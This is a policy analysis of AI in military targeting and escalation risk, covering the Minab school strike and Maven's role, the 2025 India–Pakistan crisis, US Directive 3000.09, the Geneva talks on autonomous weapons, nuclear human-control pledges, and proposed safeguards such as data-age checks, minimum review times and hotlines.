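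The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, but accounts differ on which one. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack, while Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, quotes the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The report may contain both.

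### What the software did and what people did

Bloomberg's sources in the internal review gave the most detailed account of AI's role. Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

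Other accounts put more of the blame on people, including *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

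The published accounts don't explain how staff could have both ignored warnings about old data and relied on software that failed to warn them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or were so general and frequent that nobody connected them with this building. In either case, the software repeated a years-old human error, and people approved the strike without checking it. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is an overstatement, because the sources in the review described AI as one of several causes.

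Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, but after the strike it added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. The role of language models is even less clear. According to Amnesty International USA, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

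More time alone might not have saved the school. The wrong label went uncorrected for about nine years, and for nearly all of that time nobody was in a hurry. A recent satellite image or a web search could have exposed the mistake in minutes if someone had been responsible for checking. Much as in the earlier incidents, the staff lacked a second source.

Political decisions had made such a check less likely. On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Shortly after the war began, Hegseth criticized "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference (NPR, 2026). Lawfare argues that the important question is how the Defense Department conducts its targeting, not whether AI was part of the kill chain. It cites a 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which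 US forces misidentified their target and killed ten civilians.

Software might also have caught the error. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggested that a program could compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Such a program would have had a good chance of noticing a school with its own website, and it could check a thousand targets as easily as one. But CNN's sources described warnings that officials could ignore, and the program would help only if someone had to resolve each discrepancy before the strike.

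The deaths in Minab are civilian harm rather than escalation, and none of these accounts attributes Iran's retaliation to the strike on the school. The error is still relevant to escalation because an outdated label could also lead to a strike on something other than a school. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military agency. If one label in a thousand were that badly wrong, 13,000 targets in a month would include 13 mislabeled ones, and one of those might belong to a country outside the war.

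### A strike planned years ahead

RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, contrasts Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, a US attack on Iran's nuclear sites eight months earlier. On the night of June 21, 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew toward Iran while others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. In about 25 minutes, the seven bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine launched cruise missiles at Isfahan.

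Planners had spent years studying the sites, testing the bomb and working out how many each target needed, so the pilots had few important decisions left to make. Oktenli argues that this is a good model of command when software works faster than people can think, because people made the hard choices when they had time and full information. In his view, Epic Fury removed the time when someone might have noticed that the data on the school were about nine years old.

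Oktenli answers two objections to the comparison. The first is that Midnight Hammer was easier because the United States had watched a few fixed sites for years. He agrees but says the school was not hard to identify, and he blames a process that never required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that militaries cannot script most operations in advance. He agrees with this too, and asks only that every operation, however fast, include a step where someone validates the data in a way that others can later inspect.

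His replies are reasonable, but CNN's reporting complicates the first one. If the platform did warn staff to re-verify old intelligence, they had a chance to check it and didn't. This supports his case for an obligation but weakens his claim that compressed time "precisely" explains the missing check. The two operations differed in size, targets, preparation and purpose, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

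The comparison is also less useful for judging escalation risk, because careful planning, like better sensors, protects mainly against accidental escalation. A government could spend ten years planning an attack on another state's nuclear facilities, and the attack could still start a war.

Oktenli points out that a shared targeting system could draw an allied government into an escalation it would have refused to join, if the system leaves its commanders only seconds to object. NATO commanders have long held "red cards", the right to refuse their country's participation in a strike that breaks its national rules, but they need time to see the proposed target, the intelligence and the legal basis before refusing.

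### A hearing in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the congressional body that published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held a hearing on the subject on September 16, 2026. The witnesses, none of them from the Pentagon or Palantir, were Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

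Witnesses at a hearing on human rights and civilian protection warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike gives some support to the warning, because by most accounts a person approved it. However, the hearing was not about escalation.

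Feldstein told O'Connor something similar in November. He said that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that flaws in a system's design can cause outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, was more concerned with the assess stage. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answer was right, since a force that doesn't study the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping.

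Lewis was talking about civilian casualties, but assessment also affects what governments believe about each other. Trump blamed Iran for Minab when some of his officials already had evidence against that claim. American leaders also gave a false account of the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In a war that both sides were trying to end, falsely accusing a government of killing more than a hundred children could make it much harder for that government to compromise.

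### India and Pakistan in 2025

The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan fits fears of nuclear escalation more closely, since both countries have nuclear weapons. After an attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, they exchanged air strikes, missiles, drones and cyberattacks. The researcher Saima Afzal reports in Asia Times that Indian officials later acknowledged using a data-driven targeting system. It combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of intelligence, including signal patterns and past movements. The officials said it was about 94% accurate.

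The 94% figure could mean that 94% of identifications were correct, that 94% of weapons hit what they were aimed at, or something else. If it refers to identifications, 300 strikes would include about 18 on the wrong object. Afzal points out that missiles, radars and command posts in the region often serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so even one of those errors could look like an attack on a nuclear deterrent.

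The 20 years of stored intelligence help software recognize a unit from its habits, but they also contain old labels, and the Minab strike shows the harm an old label can cause. Afzal recommends continuously auditing such data, checking sensitive targets against several sources, and improving hotlines between the two governments.

Afzal argues that the system shortened the time between detection and action and left less room for political decisions. She gives no figures for that time and identifies no step in the crisis that the system caused. By her account, the two countries contained the conflict through restraint, private communication and outside mediation. The crisis is evidence that a government can use such software against a nuclear-armed neighbor without losing control, but it is only one case, and both governments seem to have wanted to limit the conflict.

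False information may have been a more immediate danger than fast targeting. According to the policy website South Asian Voices, cited by Akita, unverified videos, some apparently manipulated with AI, spread widely in both countries' media during the clash. A false video of a burning air base could persuade the public that their country had suffered a major attack. Under pressure to retaliate, the government might then escalate before it had disproved the story with its own sensors.

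### Autonomous weapons on both sides

None of these wars is an example of opposing autonomous weapons escalating against each other. In Iran, US software's documented role was to propose and rank targets for people to approve. Altmann and Sauer's flash-war argument requires autonomous weapons on both sides, so Epic Fury is no evidence for it and little evidence against it. India and Pakistan both used drones in 2025, but Afzal describes officials as controlling decisions throughout.

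Ukraine comes closer to the necessary conditions, because two well-armed forces are in constant contact and both use large numbers of drones. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He and the other Ukrainian makers in the article leave the final strike decision to a person because they consider the risk of hitting civilians too high. This supports Horowitz's view that forces want weapons they can control, even when fighting for their country's survival.

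Those makers could change their minds if automatic targeting improved or if jamming cut too many operators off from their drones. Russian and Ukrainian drones might then start returning each other's fire without anyone's approval. But the two countries are already fighting a full-scale war, so a clash between their drones probably wouldn't escalate it much. A similar clash between American and Chinese drones in peacetime could be the first combat between the two governments in decades.

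## Rules: which stages they cover

No treaty requires Ukrainian drone makers to leave the final decision to a person, so those who do have chosen to. Most of the rules that governments have written or are negotiating cover the engage stage. These rules suit a government that mainly fears a flash war, but one that worries more about false warnings or bad target lists would need rules for software that doesn't fire weapons.

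| Rule | Stages it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Engage, plus earlier functions built into a weapon | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mainly engage, if they produce a text | No, states have agreed only to keep talking |
| Political Declaration on military AI | All six, in general terms | No |
| Pledges on nuclear use | The decision to launch, and in some cases the information behind it | No |
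| Law on precautions in attack | Fix, target and engage | Yes, but its purpose is to protect civilians |

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to make failures rarer and less damaging. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

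A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's reading is more convincing because the directive sets up a special review for weapons that fire without further human intervention, which it would have little reason to do if it prohibited them.

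Anyone in the department who wants to develop such a weapon must take it through that review or qualify for an exemption. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". A newer law requires the department to report any waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Cyber weapons remained exempt after the 2023 revision, as Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)). This exemption leaves a large gap if Scharre is right that attackers and defenders will hand control to machines in cyberspace first.

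The directive can cover recognition software that is part of a weapon, but it generally does not cover a headquarters program that ranks launchers and sends the list to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes widening the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands a whole force. The wider definition would include a program that decides on its own to send drones to attack. It would still exclude Maven as US officials describe it, because a person approves the strikes.

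The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

The memorandum covers more of the kill chain than the directive does. It requires all AI in national security, including decision-support systems, to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a targeting program could meet that definition even if its reviewers had only 90 seconds for each nomination. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*,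 would require the department to review and verify AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons.

Anthropic, a private company, also set its limit at the engage stage. Early in 2026 it refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Neither safeguard would stop a model from proposing targets to an officer.

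### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They agreed early on that people should keep control, but not on what people should control. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) lists proposals for human control over weapons, their critical functions, attacks, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. A rule requiring control over the targeting process could apply as early as the find stage, while a rule requiring control over the final decision might not cover any stage before the shot.

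By November 2026 more than 100 states wanted a new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, was pushing for a treaty within a year. The United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On November 21, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks will continue until 2028.

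### What a rule on selecting and engaging leaves out

Suppose the talks succeed and states ban every weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A state could still use software to find, label and rank a missile truck and recommend a bomb, as long as an officer then approved the strike. If that software and an autonomous drone used the same recognition program, both could make the same mistake, but the ban would apply only to the drone.

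The ban would also miss decisions that involve no target, such as dispersing bombers because of a false warning or publicly blaming the wrong country for a cyberattack. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. They add that the talks on autonomous weapons have shaped ideas about human control in this field, although states dispute whether the same principles apply. Those ideas are hard to carry over partly because being able to stop a weapon does not help an officer judge whether a warning is true.

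Such a ban would still help prevent a flash war, because it would remove permission to fire on sensor data alone, which is one of the four conditions for such a war. But it would give armed forces a reason to keep a person in the process just to comply, however little time that person had.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is much broader, applying to military AI in general, including decision support. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. It asks states to train the people who use these systems to guard against automation bias. But it is not legally binding and sets no numerical requirements, so a state that gives reviewers only 30 seconds could still claim to comply.

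### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Seven nuclear-armed states have made statements in favor of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

A pledge's wording determines which stages it covers. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the satellite warning that reaches a president, and therefore the find stage. The Trump administration used similar language in May 2026. But the joint affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". India also refers to decisions. Russia says human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, but it objects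 to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

These are political commitments, although the US Congress has written a version into law as a statement of policy. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Su and colleagues also find that states have not said which specific actions must stay under human oversight.

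*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system, also called Perimeter, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, as Horowitz's argument about second-strike confidence also implies. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Analysts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Because people would still have carried out the launch, a government could claim that even this system kept humans in control.

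The pledges also cover only a state's own nuclear weapons. A country can honor its pledge while its software tracks another country's launchers and nominates them for conventional strikes. Those strikes could pressure the other government to launch its nuclear weapons before they are destroyed.

### The law on precautions

People often answer calls for new rules by saying that the law of war already covers the earlier stages, which is largely true for the protection of civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so the duties begin well before anyone fires. These people must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its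 own military rules require feasible precautions. These duties still apply to a commander who strikes a school on the basis of an old label, even if software recommended the strike.

The law requires a commander to make the checks that are feasible in the circumstances, so one with two minutes to decide may have to check less than one with two days. Faster software could make this weakness worse. It is less clear whether a force may rely on time pressure that its own process created.

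The larger problem is that the law is not designed to prevent escalation. A strike on an Iskander launcher in an empty forest can pass every legal test. The rules on precautions do not require the commander to ask whether the launcher carries a nuclear warhead or what the enemy's leaders will conclude from losing it. The rules also apply only to attacks, meaning acts of violence, so they do not govern a decision to put missiles on alert.

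The UN Charter comes closer, since it limits when a state may use force at all. A government that retaliates against the wrong country may well violate it. But the Charter doesn't specify how sure a government must be about who attacked it, and other states would normally judge the retaliation after it had happened.

### Checking warnings and target data

At the find stage, a government could order its forces to stay at their normal alert level until a different kind of sensor has confirmed a warning. In the earlier illustration, requiring a second independent detector to agree made alarms far more reliable but raised the share of real attacks missed from 1% to about 2%. Generals could find that increase hard to accept, since Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing a real attack may push states toward more automation. An enemy might also destroy the second sensor first, so the order would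 have to specify what forces should do in that case.

An opponent can see radars and satellites but not the order that connects them to the bombers. Sharing some warning data would give the opponent partial evidence of that order. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a center in Moscow to share such data, but it never began operating.

A check on the age of target data belongs to the fix and target stages. Each record would show when somebody last confirmed what the object was, and the software would block an out-of-date target from going to approval until an analyst had looked at new evidence. It has to block the target because staff can ignore a warning, as they reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. If 300 of a day's 1,000 nominations were out of date and each took 20 minutes to recheck, rechecking them would take 100 hours, which is the work of about 13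 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A large force could provide that many. The age limit would have to vary by target, since a year may be reasonable for a bunker while ten minutes is too long for a moving truck.

No state will open its target database to an enemy, so an opponent could not verify this check. The state's own auditors could, if the system recorded who updated each date and what they looked at. The check would mainly prevent accidental escalation, such as a strike on a building that has become an embassy. It would do nothing about a correctly identified command post that also serves nuclear forces, unless the target's record had a separate entry for that nuclear role and the system referred such targets to a more senior officer.

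### Time to review and permission to fire

A minimum review time would keep the approval button locked for, say, ten minutes after a nomination reached the reviewer. For 1,000 nominations a day, this comes to about 167 hours of review, or 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A more serious problem is that a launcher can leave in ten minutes, so commanders would want an exception for urgent targets. Those are the targets for which forces most want fast software, so the exception could leave the rule with little effect. The rule also can't ensure that reviewers use the ten minutes to examine the nomination, or that waiting improves their information. The captain of the *Vincennes* gained extra minutes by waiting, but they brought him only worse information.

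An opponent cannot tell from its count of strikes whether 20 or 200 people reviewed them. As with the age of data, only a state's own inspectors could check the time stamps.

The simplest safeguard at the engage stage is to require a person's approval before a weapon fires. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, lists a human in the loop first among five safeguards it wants Congress to write into law. If jamming cut the link to the operator, the drone would fly home or crash without attacking. This would break the cycle of automated attack and response that a flash war depends on.

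*Defining Autonomy* explains why the military disadvantage is large. Most drones depend on a continuous link and become useless when an enemy severs it, and a single strike by a small drone can occupy three to six people. Bondar and Mande describe Russia as already fielding autonomous systems and learning from each engagement, and conclude that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". A state that adopted the default alone would give its enemy a reason to invest in jammers.

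Verification is also difficult. Altmann and Sauer's objection to verifying a ban by inspection applies here, because an owner could change the software minutes after the inspectors left. An opponent could jam a drone to see whether it still attacked, but this would be reckless in a crisis.

### Talking to the other side

Hotlines can help at any stage where minutes or hours are available. A government warned about truck movements can ask the other side to explain them, and one whose drone has fired by mistake can say so before the victim decides how to respond. The equipment costs almost nothing, but the caller may reveal what its sensors can detect, and waiting for an answer gives a real attacker more time. Both sides can test the line regularly, but neither can verify that what it hears is true. A hotline also depends on the other side answering, and China's defense minister declined a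 call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other and agreed to meet regularly to discuss incidents. The new agreement would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could grow out of existing US-Chinese talks on maritime incidents. If an American drone rammed a Chinese one, officials who already knew each other would have somewhere to discuss whether it was a malfunction.

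The agreement addresses the step from a clash to a wider war, where leaders' beliefs about what happened matter most. Participants would give up some secrecy about where their systems operate and how they behave, and perhaps some freedom to harass the other side's patrols. If the agreement also included rules of conduct, such as a minimum distance between drones, each side could verify compliance with its own radar and cameras, without inspecting any software. Compliance would therefore be easier to check than any safeguard inside the other side's headquarters.

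Its reach is limited for the same reason. Software that misreads satellite images never comes into contact with the other side's forces, so it produces no incident to discuss until somebody acts on its output. Horowitz also mentions possible agreements on human involvement in early warning, which would address that problem more directly but be much harder to verify. He does not regard confidence-building measures of this kind as a panacea.

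### What a delay before firing can do

In the earlier illustration of a flash war, the exchange grew a hundredfold in 26 seconds, at one answer a second. If both sides' weapons had to wait ten minutes before each of the 26 answers, the same growth would take four hours and 20 minutes, long enough for the two governments to call each other and order their drones to withdraw. The rule would have to exempt interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, and it would be hard to maintain unless both sides accepted it.

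Suppose the mistake is a false warning at midnight. One government disperses its bombers, and by 1 a.m. the other has put its missiles on alert. Each side's sensors then detect the other's real preparations. At 6 a.m. the first government's leaders decide an attack is coming and approve a strike on the other's missiles. A ten-minute delay before firing postpones the strike to 6:10.

The leaders could change their minds in those ten minutes, as Trump did over Iran in 2019. But they would still be relying on the same false picture, which six hours of real military movements had made more convincing. A radar check at 12:05, before the bombers moved, would have been much more likely to stop the crisis.
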